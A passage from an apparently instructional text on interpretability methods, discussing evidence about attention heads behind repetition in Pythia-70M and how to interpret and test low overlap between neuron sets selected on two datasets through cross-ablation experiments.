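The differences were weaker in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both situations. Some of the difference in confidence also comes from the design, because Mahaut and Franzon selected natural prompts that led to repetition but started the copying prompts from a single copy of a phrase, which they hadn't selected for leading to repetition. They did not ablate the heads or test whether the heads from one situation could sustain the loop in the other. Their case for partly different mechanisms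 is therefore reasonable, but it rests on the agreement between several kinds of evidence rather than on the difference between the lists of heads.

### What follows from a low overlap

If the overlap between two datasets' neuron sets is clearly below the repeatability within each dataset, and the sets are the same size, the researcher can conclude that the data affect which neurons the method selects. She can also say that few neurons are in the top 100 for both datasets. She can't conclude that the other 75 neurons on list A are irrelevant to dataset B, because they may have just missed the cutoff for list B, or neurons with a similar role may have been selected instead.

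To find out, she could ablate the 75 neurons found only on dataset A and measure performance on both datasets, then repeat this with the 75 found only on dataset B. If each group matters mainly on its own dataset, the two datasets depend on different neurons. Han and colleagues' ablations across domains are evidence of this kind. If each group matters about equally on both datasets, the low IoU came from the selection method. If neither group has much effect, backups may be compensating for the ablated neurons, so she should ablate both groups together.

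She should then run the model on each dataset using only the neurons found in the other, as she would to test a high overlap. Poor performance would support different mechanisms if each set works on its own dataset and on fresh samples of it. Even then, the two sets could perform equivalent computations in different parts of the model, as when a model keeps separate copies of one circuit for two languages. To claim that the computations differ, she would need to show what the neurons do differently, as Franco and colleagues did for the signals to the name mover head.
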